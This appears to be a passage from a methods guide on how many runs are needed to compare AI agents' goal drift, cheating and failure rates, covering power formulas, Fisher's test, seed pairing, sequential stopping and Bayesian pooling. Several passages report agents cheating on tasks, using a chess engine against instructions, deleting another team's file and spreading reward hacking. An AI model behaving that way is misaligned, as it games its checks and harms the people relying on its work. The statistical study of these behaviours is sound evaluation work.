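The counts of 39 and 113 are probably too low. For each model, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took the widest gap among three agents, which is likely to be wide partly by luck. Even if the three agents were equally good, the best and worst averages of about 50 runs each would typically differ by 0.0025. If the true gap on GLM-5.3 Flash were 0.0025 instead of 0.0039, detecting it would take about 280 runs per arm. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out this problem and recommend basing a new comparison on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

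The same selection happens when only significant results attract attention. In a small experiment, an observed gap has to be large to be significant, so most significant gaps are ones that chance has enlarged. The next table assumes a true gap of 0.10 and a known standard deviation of 0.20.

| Runs per arm | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap, relative to the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
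| 5 | 12% | 0.25 | 3.1 times |
| 10 | 20% | 0.18 | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 35% | 0.12 | 1.7 times |
| 63 | 80% | 0.07 | 1.1 times |

With five runs per arm, any significant difference an experiment reports will be the wrong size, and about 1 in 40 significant results will favor the worse model. The results in the first row are worse still when the standard deviation has to be estimated.

Low power also increases the share of significant results that are false. Suppose half of all tested pairs of models differ by 0.10 and the other half don't differ at all. Out of 100 comparisons with five runs per arm, about 6 would find a real difference and 2.5 would be false positives, so almost 30% of the significant results would be wrong. With 63 runs per arm, that share would be 6%.

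A team that bases a replication on an exaggerated published gap will plan too few runs. If a five-run study reports a gap of 0.31 where the true gap is 0.10, the formula gives 7 runs per arm instead of 63, and the replication will probably fail.

### Drift rates

Scores that are all 0 or 1 have a variance of p × (1 − p), where p is the true drift rate, so the formula for means becomes

runs per arm = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

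For drift rates of 10% and 30%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 59.

The formula approximates the counts with a bell curve, which fits poorly when only a few runs drift. Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation. It holds the total number of drifting runs fixed and computes how often randomly relabeling the runs would split the drifting ones between the models at least as unevenly as the real labels do. This test is more conservative, so it needs more runs. The last column gives an estimate of how many, using a standard continuity correction.

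| True drift rates | Runs per arm by the formula | Runs per arm for Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 17 | 22 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 69 |
| 20% and 40% | 79 | 89 |
| 1% and 5% | 282 | 330 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 471 |

Comparing two models on rare drift takes many runs, even when one drifts several times as often as the other, because most runs end without any drift. None of the drift studies with 3 to 20 runs per arm comes close to the number needed to tell a 10% drift rate from a 30% one.

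A small number of runs can be enough to detect a very large difference. In Voroshilov's email experiment, violations occurred in 4 of 15 runs in one group and 13 of 15 in the other, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0025. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, found an even larger difference when asking OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of its ability. The agent used a chess engine in 20 of 20 attempts with the original prompt, but in 0 of 5 after Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the agent's own reasoning. The p-value is about 0.00002, although one arm has only five runs.

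### Where no result can be significant

With three runs per arm, Fisher's test cannot reach the 5% level. Even if one model drifts in all three runs and the other in none, the p-value is 0.10, the same minimum as in the permutation test.

The startup simulation by Chen and colleagues ran each of its 16 models three times, which is too few to show a significant difference in bankruptcies between any two of them. All three companies run by GLM 5.1 went bankrupt and none of the three run by Qwen 3.7 Max did, but even that difference is not significant by Fisher's test.

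With five runs per arm, the test requires a split of at least 4 drifting runs against 0, or 5 against 1. For other sample sizes, the table shows how many drifting runs one arm needs when the other has none, and the power for two pairs of true rates.

| Runs per arm | Smallest significant split | p-value | Power for 10% against 30% | Power for 10% against 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | – | 0% | 0% |
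| 4 | 4 to 0 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 43% |
| 5 | 4 to 0 | 0.048 | 2% | 74% |
| 6 | 5 to 0 | 0.015 | 0.6% | 66% |
| 7 | 5 to 0 | 0.021 | 1.5% | 84% |
| 10 | 5 to 0 | 0.033 | 6% | 96% |

An experiment with five runs per arm has a 2% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 30%, so running it for that purpose wastes money. Adding a sixth run per arm lowers the power, because a split of 4 to 0 has a p-value of 0.048 with five runs per arm and 0.061 with six.

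None of this shows in the formula's output. For rates of 10% and 90%, it gives three runs per arm, but Fisher's test has zero power at that size and needs seven runs per arm.

### Time until drift

When runs are compared by their time until drift, the number of drifts observed determines the power. The usual test is the log-rank test, which compares the number of drifts observed for each model at every step with the number expected if both models had the same hazard. The statistician David Schoenfeld derived the formula used to plan it.

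The derivation resembles the one for means, but works with the logarithm of the hazard. The logarithm of an estimated hazard has a variance of about one divided by the number of drifts. If D drifts divide evenly between the arms, each arm contributes 2/D, and the difference between the two logarithms has a standard error of √(4/D). Setting the logarithm of the hazard ratio equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

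total drifts in both arms = 31.4 ÷ (ln hazard ratio)².

Detecting a doubled hazard takes about 66 drifts in total, a tripled hazard about 26, and a hazard 1.5 times as high about 191. The startup benchmark's 48 runs contain 25 bankruptcies across all 16 models, slightly fewer than a comparison of just two models needs to detect a tripled hazard.

We calculate the number of runs by dividing the number of drifts needed by the average share of runs that drift before the horizon. Suppose one model has a hazard of 1% per step and the other 2%. At a horizon of 30 steps, 26% and 45% of their runs drift, an average of 36%. The experiment then needs about 183 runs in total, or 92 per arm.

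| Horizon | Runs that drift in each arm | Runs per arm, comparing times | Runs per arm, comparing drift rates at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 26% and 45% | 92 | 92 |
| 60 steps | 45% and 70% | 57 | 58 |
| 120 steps | 70% and 91% | 41 | 52 |
| none | 100% and 100% | 33 | – |

Recording exact drift times barely reduces the number of runs needed unless the experiment is long enough for most runs to drift, because the information in a shorter experiment comes mostly from whether each run drifted. A longer horizon reduces the number of runs needed but makes each one longer. If experimenters stop every run as soon as it drifts, the total number of steps is nearly the same at all three horizons, between about 4,500 and 4,700. They can then choose the horizon for other reasons, such as how long the agent will work in practice.

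When drift is rare, a comparison needs many more runs. If the hazards were 0.1% and 0.2% per step, an experiment with 30-step runs would need about 740 runs per arm to produce the required 66 drifts.

Schoenfeld's formula assumes that the ratio of the two models' hazards is the same at every step. This doesn't hold in the marshmallow data for pairs such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B, whose hazards changed differently over the run. If one model drifts early and the other late, the early and late differences can cancel out in the log-rank test. For such a pair, the formula no longer gives the right number of runs, and it is safer to compare restricted means or the share of runs surviving to a chosen step.

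### Checking the plan by simulation

A short program can test any plan before the first paid run:

1. Choose a plausible distribution of results for each model, with the smallest difference worth detecting between them. Include everything that could break the formula, such as scores piled up at 0 and 1, censored runs, and prompts shared by several runs.
2. Draw the planned number of runs for each model.
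3. Analyze them exactly as planned for the real data, with the same test and the same threshold for drift.
4. Record whether the result is significant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Give both models the same distribution and repeat the whole procedure. The share of significant results is now the false positive rate and shouldn't exceed 5%.
7. Change the number of runs until the power reaches 80%.

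A simulation with 10,000 repetitions estimates a power of 80% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and it usually runs in seconds or minutes. For two models with success rates of 10% and 90%, it would show that three runs per arm are useless and that six give less power than five.

Step 6, the comparison of two identical models, is easy to forget, but it is the only check that reveals the mistake of treating the steps of a run as independent. An analysis that makes this mistake will show excellent power in step 5 because it finds differences everywhere, even where none exist.

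The result depends on the distribution chosen in step 1. Experimenters with a small pilot should repeat the simulation with a larger spread than they saw in the pilot. Resampling five pilot runs with replacement is a poor substitute for choosing a distribution, because five runs often miss a small group of runs with very different results.

### Cheating rates of 0.8% and 4.1%

Rare events are hard to compare, and this affects current safety rankings. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one task, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a file another team was still using. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lowest of the 20 models, at 0.8%.

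Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports scores of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios across 11 environments and ran each variant five times. One variant per scenario would make 125 runs per model. But 4.1% isn't a multiple of 1/125, so some scenarios must have more than one variant, and each model must have had more than 125 runs.

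Separating true rates of 0.8% and 4.1% takes

7.85 × (0.0079 + 0.0393) ÷ 0.033² ≈ 340

independent runs per arm, or about 400 for Fisher's test. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about as wide as an interval from 140 independent runs. With 140 runs per arm, the power would be a little over 40%. The order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore plausible but not well established.

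Repeating the same 25 scenarios adds a limited amount of information, because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. If the intraclass correlation were 0.3, for example, no number of repeats would give more information than 25 ÷ 0.3, or about 83, independent runs. This limit reaches 340 only if the correlation is below about 0.07. Every model faces the same scenarios, so some of the variation between scenarios cancels out when models are compared, but a claim about cheating in general needs more scenarios. A claim about these 25 alone would need fewer than 340 runs.

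Other gaps on the same list are much easier or much harder to confirm. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and ten independent runs of each model would distinguish it from GPT-6.2 Astra with 84% power. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, and distinguishing it from Astra would take about 16,000 runs of each model.

### Comparisons among many models

Twenty models form 190 pairs. If all 20 cheated equally often, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce up to 9 or 10 significant differences on average.

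After a Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs, each p-value has to be below 0.00026, and keeping 80% power takes 2.6 times as many runs, or about 875 per arm instead of 340. If the experimenters choose one reference model beforehand and compare only the other 19 with it, they need 1.9 times as many runs.

Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as much. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't below 0.05. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used it to test whether the larger GLM-5.3 model helped some agents more than others. The adjusted p-values for the three pairs of agents were 0.003, 0.015 and 0.71, so pi gained significantly more than each of the other two agents, whose gains did not differ significantly. They still call the result exploratory because they had not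 planned to compare these gains.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can make it impossible for a small experiment to find a significant difference. With five runs per model, the smallest p-value that Fisher's test or a permutation test can produce is about 0.008. That is just low enough when comparing four models, which form six pairs. Five models form ten pairs, which requires a p-value below 0.005, so a difference would not be significant even if one model succeeded in all five runs and the other in none.

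Picking the best and worst of several models is also a multiple comparison. In a preliminary study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six agents three times each on six model endpoints. The gap between the best and worst agents' averages was 1.0 to 3.0 times the typical gap between a single agent's best and worst runs. If the agents did not really differ, this ratio would be about 0.9. So on most of the endpoints, the apparent winner led by little more than chance would produce.

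*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether prompts can stop cheating, and its results for individual models are less certain than its overall result. It gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, with one attempt per task, for a total of 1,518 runs. Across all models, cheating fell from 33.0% without a warning to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which is far too large a change to be chance. But the paper also reports that the prompt increased cheating in four models, and each model had only 23 runs per prompt. If a model cheats 10% of the time under both prompts, 23 runs of each will show an increase 40% of the time. If the runs are treated as independent, a model that never cheated without the warning would have to cheat in at least 5 of 23 runs with it for the increase to reach p < 0.05, and in at least 9 after a Bonferroni correction for 22 models.

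Deciding on the comparisons in advance keeps their number small and visible. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) preregistered 17 experiments on how cheating spreads between agents, recording the plans before collecting the data. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 1,200 per experiment. In one, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated on a new task, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Detecting a gap that large takes about 24 independent runs per arm, so the larger samples can detect much smaller effects. Another experiment linked agents in networks of 256, where they influenced each other, so its independent unit is the network.

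*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) measured how many runs it takes to separate most of the models in a set. Ten open-weight models played five games from game theory against each other. In every game, the share of pairs that could be told apart stopped rising at about 150 seeds, and the team used 300 seeds for single-round games. Some pairs may need more than 150 seeds, perhaps because the models are too similar, and the plateau also depends on which ten models were chosen. The team could run only one seed for each program that learns over 300 rounds which model to use. Those 300 rounds form a single run, because each choice depends on the results of earlier rounds.

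### What an adequate comparison costs

Chen and colleagues list the API fees for each model's best run in the startup simulation: $348 for Claude Opus 4.8, $265 for Claude Fable 5, $153 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $67 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At those prices, comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 costs about $614 per pair of runs.

| Comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 | Runs per arm | API fees |
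|---|---|---|
| Three runs, as in the published benchmark | 3 | $1,800 |
| Means one standard deviation apart | 16 | $9,800 |
| Bankruptcy rates of 10% and 30% | 59 | $36,000 |
| Means half a standard deviation apart | 63 | $39,000 |
| Bankruptcy rates of 5% and 10% | 432 | $265,000 |

The estimates are probably somewhat high, because the best runs lasted all 500 days and a bankrupt company stops generating fees. Using cheaper models would reduce the cost more. Distinguishing bankruptcy rates of 10% and 30% between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, at $67 and $68 per run, would cost about $8,000.

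It is often more useful to start with the budget and work out how large a gap the team could detect. A budget of $5,000 buys eight runs each of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, enough to detect a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. If a gap that large is implausible, or a smaller one would matter, the team should change the design or the question before spending the money.

### What a null result allows one to say

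A difference that isn't significant may be zero or too small for the experiment to detect. Suppose one model drifts in 1 of 5 runs and another in 2 of 5. The observed difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, of −31 to +60 points. These results are compatible with either model drifting much more often than the other, so "we found no difference" would be a misleading summary.

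Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had far more data but did not make such a claim. The larger GLM-5.3 model failed to deliver a usable program that followed the rules in 12 of 156 runs, compared with 6 of 156 for the smaller one (Fisher's test, p = 0.22). They write that these are too few failures to call the larger model less reliable, and report the failure counts next to its better scores. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points. If the observed rates were the true ones, 156 runs per arm would give only about 30% power, and detecting the difference would take about 570 per arm.

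Calculating power from the observed gap after a null result adds no information beyond the p-value, because a result that just misses significance always gives a power of about 50%. The interval for the difference is more informative, since it shows which differences are still consistent with the data.

To claim that two models drift about equally, experimenters have to choose a margin beforehand, such as 0.10 on the drift score, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within plus or minus that margin. The usual procedure uses a 90% interval, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. If the models are equal, showing equivalence with 80% power takes about 17 × variance ÷ margin² runs per arm. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a margin of 0.10, that is 69 runs per arm, slightly more than the 63 needed to detect a difference of 0.10.

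## Ways to learn more from each run

Few teams can afford 60 or more long runs per model. They can use fewer if they remove some random variation from the comparison, stop as soon as the answer is clear, or use what they know about similar models. Each method adds an assumption that plain independent runs don't need.

### Pairing runs by environment seed

Two models that run with the same environment seed face the same stocks and complaints. A harsh set of messages tends to raise both models' drift scores, so part of its effect cancels out of the difference between them. Sharing seeds in this way is called common random numbers.

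Suppose single runs of either model have variance σ², and the scores of two runs with the same seed have correlation ρ. The variance of the difference within a pair is then

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

With unrelated seeds, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ². A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and therefore the number of runs needed, so a comparison that needed 63 runs per model needs about 32. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) cut the number of simulations more than tenfold in some applications to health and disease, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9.

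Language-model agents are unlikely to reach such values, because the environment seed doesn't control token sampling. If the environment accounts for 30% of the variance between runs and affects both models in the same way, the correlation is 0.3 and pairing reduces the number of runs needed by 30%. The reduction is smaller if the environment affects the models differently.

Experimenters analyze the pairs by subtracting one score from the other for each seed and computing a t interval from the differences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* compares two configurations this way, using five tasks in place of seeds. The average lead shrank from 0.054 with one run per task to 0.0035 with three, and the interval for the three-run average was −0.0005 to 0.0074. Pairing removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks, but not the random variation between runs of the same task.

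Pairing also leaves fewer independent values for estimating the spread, which widens the t interval. With ten pairs, a correlation slightly above 0.1 between paired runs is enough to offset this, but five pairs need about 0.3 and three pairs need more than 0.5. Pairing weakens exact tests more. A paired permutation test swaps the two models' labels within each pair, and with five pairs its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625. Shuffling the labels among ten unpaired runs can give a p-value as low as 0.008. So with five seeds, the paired test can't reach the 5% level even if one model drifts in every run and the other in none.

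### When paired worlds diverge

Using the same seed doesn't guarantee that two agents meet the same events. Many simulations take all their random numbers from one generator, in order, so a single extra draw shifts every later one. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a number to check whether the vaccine protected someone, so every later infection and recovery gets a different number than it would without the vaccine.

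The startup simulation by Chen and colleagues has a separate random number generator for each part of the world, so repeated market research reveals the same new customer groups in the same order whatever prices the agent sets. Buffalo and colleagues consider separate generators only a partial solution, because an extra draw within one part still shifts the later draws in that part. They recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "complaint in quarter 12", so that the order of events no longer matters. Experimenters can check their simulation by adding draws whose results are never used and seeing if the outcome changes. They should use a scripted agent for this check, since a language model's behavior would vary anyway.

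Even perfect labels can't match an event that happens in only one of the two paired runs. In the trading simulation by Arike and colleagues, the approving articles and the portfolio depend on the agent's own trades, so two runs may match well at step 5 but hardly at all by step 30. If the correlation between paired runs fell from 0.6 to 0.1 between those steps, pairing would reduce the number of runs needed to compare early drift by 60%, but the number needed to compare late drift by only 10%. The estimated difference would still be unbiased.

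*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested several agent designs on the same list of environment seeds, which fixed the hidden starting state and the observation noise. The plan was to run 300 environment seeds with three sampling seeds each, but that required about 100,000 calls to a paid model, so the main comparison used 40 environment seeds with one sampling seed each. Dropping the repeats rather than more of the environment seeds was sensible, because each additional environment seed also covers another version of the environment.

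### Why one fixed seed is not enough

Because Chen and colleagues ran all 48 simulations with seed 42, their results describe a single market. If Claude Fable 5's strategy suited that market, all three of its runs would benefit, and more runs with seed 42 would not reveal the advantage.

With the same 48 runs, the team could have used three seeds and run every model once on each. The three differences between any two models would then come from three different markets. The interval would still be very wide, but it would include some of the variation between markets.

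### Many runs from one shared history

Menon and colleagues started several runs from the same history to test whether newer models adopt the drift of a weaker one. They chose one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini, instructed to maximize profit, had drifted. Each newer model continued from the end of that run ten times, for 10 steps each time, with the earlier history in its context and the pressure still applied. These continuations used different environment seeds and a temperature of 1.0.

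Without a takeover, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. After a takeover, the standard models typically took on some drift, and Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually made it worse. The reasoning models resisted drift more. The thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently.

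Most models also varied considerably between runs. The published bands extend one standard error on each side of the mean, so the standard deviation of single runs is about 3.2 times that distance. Menon and colleagues conclude that resistance to inherited drift is brittle and sensitive to minor changes in the context. The variation is consistent with this, but it also includes the effect of token sampling, so it doesn't show that any particular change in the context mattered.

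In other takeovers, GPT-4o-mini handed over after a goal switch or in the hospital simulation. Different models recovered each time:

| What GPT-4o-mini did before the takeover | Models that recovered |
|---|---|
| 30 trading steps under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| 16 trading steps with an instrumental goal, then 10 more | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) |
| 32 trading steps with an instrumental goal, then 10 more | GPT-5.1 |
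| Hospital queue under pressure | all except Qwen3-235B |
| Hospital queue with a goal switch | all except Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash |

These situations differ in more than the history, so the table can't show how much two histories of the same kind would differ. But it shows that a ranking from one takeover may not hold for another. Arike and colleagues also found that the history mattered when two models continued each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less at every length of the instrumental phase when it continued a history from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of its own, although most of the individual differences were not significant.

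Running ten 10-step continuations from one shared 30-step history takes 130 steps, whereas ten separate 40-step runs take 400. Sharing a history also makes the comparison between models fairer, since they all start from the same portfolio. If drift is rare, the experimenters can use every continuation to study what happens after it.

But for claims about drifted histories in general, the ten continuations form a single cluster, so the sample size is one.

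The formula for prompts and runs also works for histories and continuations. As a made-up example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 between the true averages of different histories and 0.20 between continuations of the same history.

| Histories | Continuations of each | Standard error | Steps for one tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.163 | 130 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.092 | 250 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.079 | 400 |

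A team with one history would calculate a standard error of 0.063 from its ten runs, less than half the correct value.

Adding histories takes relatively few extra steps when several models share them. Running ten continuations with each of seven newer models takes 700 steps, and generating a single history takes another 30. Using ten histories instead of one would raise the total from 730 to 1,000 steps, and the older GPT-4o-mini would run all the extra steps. Each model would continue each history once. The analyst would compare two models by subtracting their scores within each history and computing a t interval from the ten differences. If a model continues each history more than once, the analyst should first average its scores within each history or cluster the errors by history.

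If experimenters choose the histories with the most dramatic drift, the results apply only to dramatic cases. It is better to set a criterion in advance, such as a drift score above 0.5 at step 30, accept the first ten runs that meet it, and report how many runs it took to find them.

Even with many histories, a takeover experiment doesn't measure how often a model drifts in normal use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might never produce such a history itself. The results are most relevant where one agent continues another's work.

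### Stopping when the answer is clear

If one model is much worse than another, the difference may be obvious halfway through the experiment. But testing after every few runs and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false positive rate above 5%, because each test is another chance to get a false positive. For normally distributed scores and equally spaced tests, comparing two models that don't differ produces a false positive 8% of the time with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Five independent tests would give 23%. The rate is lower here because each test reuses the earlier data.

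Group-sequential limits solve this problem by making each look stricter, so that the false positive rate over all planned looks is 5%. Pocock's version uses the same limit every time. The O'Brien-Fleming version is extremely strict at first and close to an ordinary test at the end. With five looks, the experimenters stop if the p-value is below these limits:

| Runs per model so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
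|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 39 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 52 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 65 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Suppose again that the standard deviation is 0.20 and the true gap is 0.10. A single test at the end then needs 63 runs per model for 80% power. The O'Brien-Fleming plan needs at most 65 runs per model, and about 52 on average. If the true gap is 0.20, the same plan stops after 31 on average, and if there is no gap, it nearly always uses all 65. Pocock's limits can stop the test sooner but would need up to 77 runs per model for the same power.

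The limits control false positives but don't prevent exaggerated estimates. In this example, the experiment can stop after 26 runs per model only if the observed gap is at least 0.18, even though the true gap is 0.10. Early stopping is also of little use in experiments with five runs per model, because their smallest possible p-value, about 0.008, is far above the early O'Brien-Fleming limits.

Long agent runs add another risk because runs that end in bankruptcy finish before others that started at the same time. An experimenter who analyzes only the finished runs will overestimate the failure rate, and the bias will be larger for the model whose failures come sooner. Each interim analysis should therefore use complete batches of runs, in the order in which they started.

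### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. Experimenters can therefore look at the results as often as they like and stop for any reason, whereas group-sequential limits require a plan for the number and timing of the looks.

One way to build such a sequence is to bet against each possible drift rate. Take the claim that a model drifts in 50% of runs. A bettor starts with $1 and predicts each run from the earlier ones, with a probability of

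(drifting runs so far + 1) ÷ (runs so far + 2)

that the next run drifts. After each run, the bettor's money is multiplied by the probability the bettor gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability under the claim. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach $20, the experimenters can reject the claim.

Suppose no run drifts. The first run leaves the bettor with $1, because both probabilities are 50%. The bettor then gives the second clean run a probability of 2/3, which raises the money to $1.33, and the third a probability of 3/4, which raises it to $2. The bettor has $16 after seven clean runs and $28.44 after eight, so the experimenters can rule out a drift rate of 50% after the eighth run. A test planned for a fixed number of runs could rule it out with six.

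The confidence sequence consists of all drift rates that the bettor hasn't yet beaten. If no run drifts, its upper limits compare with the fixed-sample limits as follows:

| Clean runs | Upper limit with one planned analysis | Upper limit with a look after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 62% |
| 10 | 31% | 42% |
| 20 | 17% | 26% |
| 50 | 7% | 13% |

The wider limits are the price of looking at any time. With only one or two planned looks, group-sequential limits are usually more efficient.

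Experimenters can also stop when an interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies this to benchmarks. It stops repeating a question once the model's answers are clearly consistent, and skips the remaining questions once the interval for the whole task is narrow enough. Stopping based on width removes the incentive to stop when a favorite model is ahead. But if the width depends on the observed standard deviation, the experiment tends to stop when a few runs happen to be similar, and the interval is then too narrow.

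How much early stopping saves also depends on the benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed finished agent benchmarks in random order to find the smallest share of tasks that rarely gave a different winner than the full benchmark and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. That share was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough. These results measure agreement with the full benchmark, so they don't give the error rate for new tasks. Huang also points out that a stopping rule can have a low error rate simply because it leaves the hard comparisons undecided.

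### Borrowing information from other models

If a team has tested ten models five times each, the results from the other nine can improve its estimate for any one model. Suppose nine models have average drift scores between 0.2 and 0.4 and the tenth averages 0.6. Some of that gap is probably luck. A hierarchical Bayesian model accounts for this by treating the models' true averages as draws from a common distribution and estimating that distribution and the individual averages together.

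The result is partial pooling, a compromise between analyzing each model separately and treating them all as the same. For a model with n runs, the weight on its own average is

between-model variance ÷ (between-model variance + run variance ÷ n),

and the rest of the weight goes to the average over all models. Suppose five runs average 0.60, the overall average is 0.30, and the standard deviation is 0.20 between runs and 0.10 between models. The weight is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.008) = 0.56, so the pooled estimate is 0.47. Its uncertainty is as small as if the team had made nine runs of that model instead of five.

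Analysts can also apply the method to prompts or scenarios. It assumes that, before seeing the data, the experimenters have no reason to expect any particular member of the group to stand out. Menon's pressure experiment would violate this assumption, because GPT-4o-mini is much older than the other models and was the only one that drifted. Pooling would make GPT-4o-mini look steadier than it is and the newer models less steady. Pooling can also hide the one scenario in which a model fails badly, which may be what a safety test is meant to find. Analysts can reduce the problem by pooling only similar models or by choosing a distribution that allows for outliers.

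Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software package for such analyses, particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. For pass-or-fail results, it models the log-odds of success as a sum of effects, such as those of the language model, the subject area and the individual task, and pools the effects within each level. Luettgau and colleagues argue that it needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the effects at once. Pooling makes extreme estimates rarer, but it doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of 5%.

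*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with the bootstrap on an agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning shifted a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This is encouraging for small experiments, but stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate, because pooling makes estimates more stable even when it pulls them in the wrong direction.

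*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, fitted models with and without pooling across its five tasks, then chose between them by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Drift researchers could make the same check, but a handful of runs will rarely give a clear answer.

Pooling can also help decide which tasks should get the next runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) makes a few pilot runs on each task, then allocates further runs roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of each task's results. A task whose pilot runs all ended the same way has an observed standard deviation of zero, so it would get no further runs. The hierarchical model keeps the estimate above zero, and every task gets at least one new run.

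### How much the prior decides with five runs

The amount of pooling depends on the variation between models, which a small study can't measure well. The next table repeats the example with different assumptions about that variation.

| Assumed standard deviation between models | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.74 |
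| no pooling | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |

With only five models, an estimated standard deviation of 0.10 is compatible with true values from about 0.06 to 0.29, which covers most of this table. A full Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values instead of choosing one, but with so few models, those values depend largely on the prior.

A prior on the drift rate itself can matter even more. Suppose one of five runs drifts, and three analysts start with different priors. The second and third are as confident in theirs as if they had already seen 20 runs.

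| Prior belief | Estimate and 95% interval after 1 of 5 runs | Estimate after 10 of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every drift rate is equally plausible | 29% (4% to 64%) | 21% |
| Drift is rare, about 5% | 8% (1% to 21%) | 16% |
| Drift is common, about 50% | 44% (26% to 63%) | 29% |

After five runs, the second and third analysts' intervals don't overlap. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that very small budgets did not make its estimates more sensitive to the prior. However, it had a few answers to each of many prompts, which is far more data in total than five runs provide.

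Informative priors are useful when they rest on relevant evidence, such as 50 earlier runs of a similar model in the same simulation. The analyst should choose the prior before seeing the new results and publish the raw counts with those results. If a reasonable change to the prior reverses the conclusion, the experiment needs more runs.
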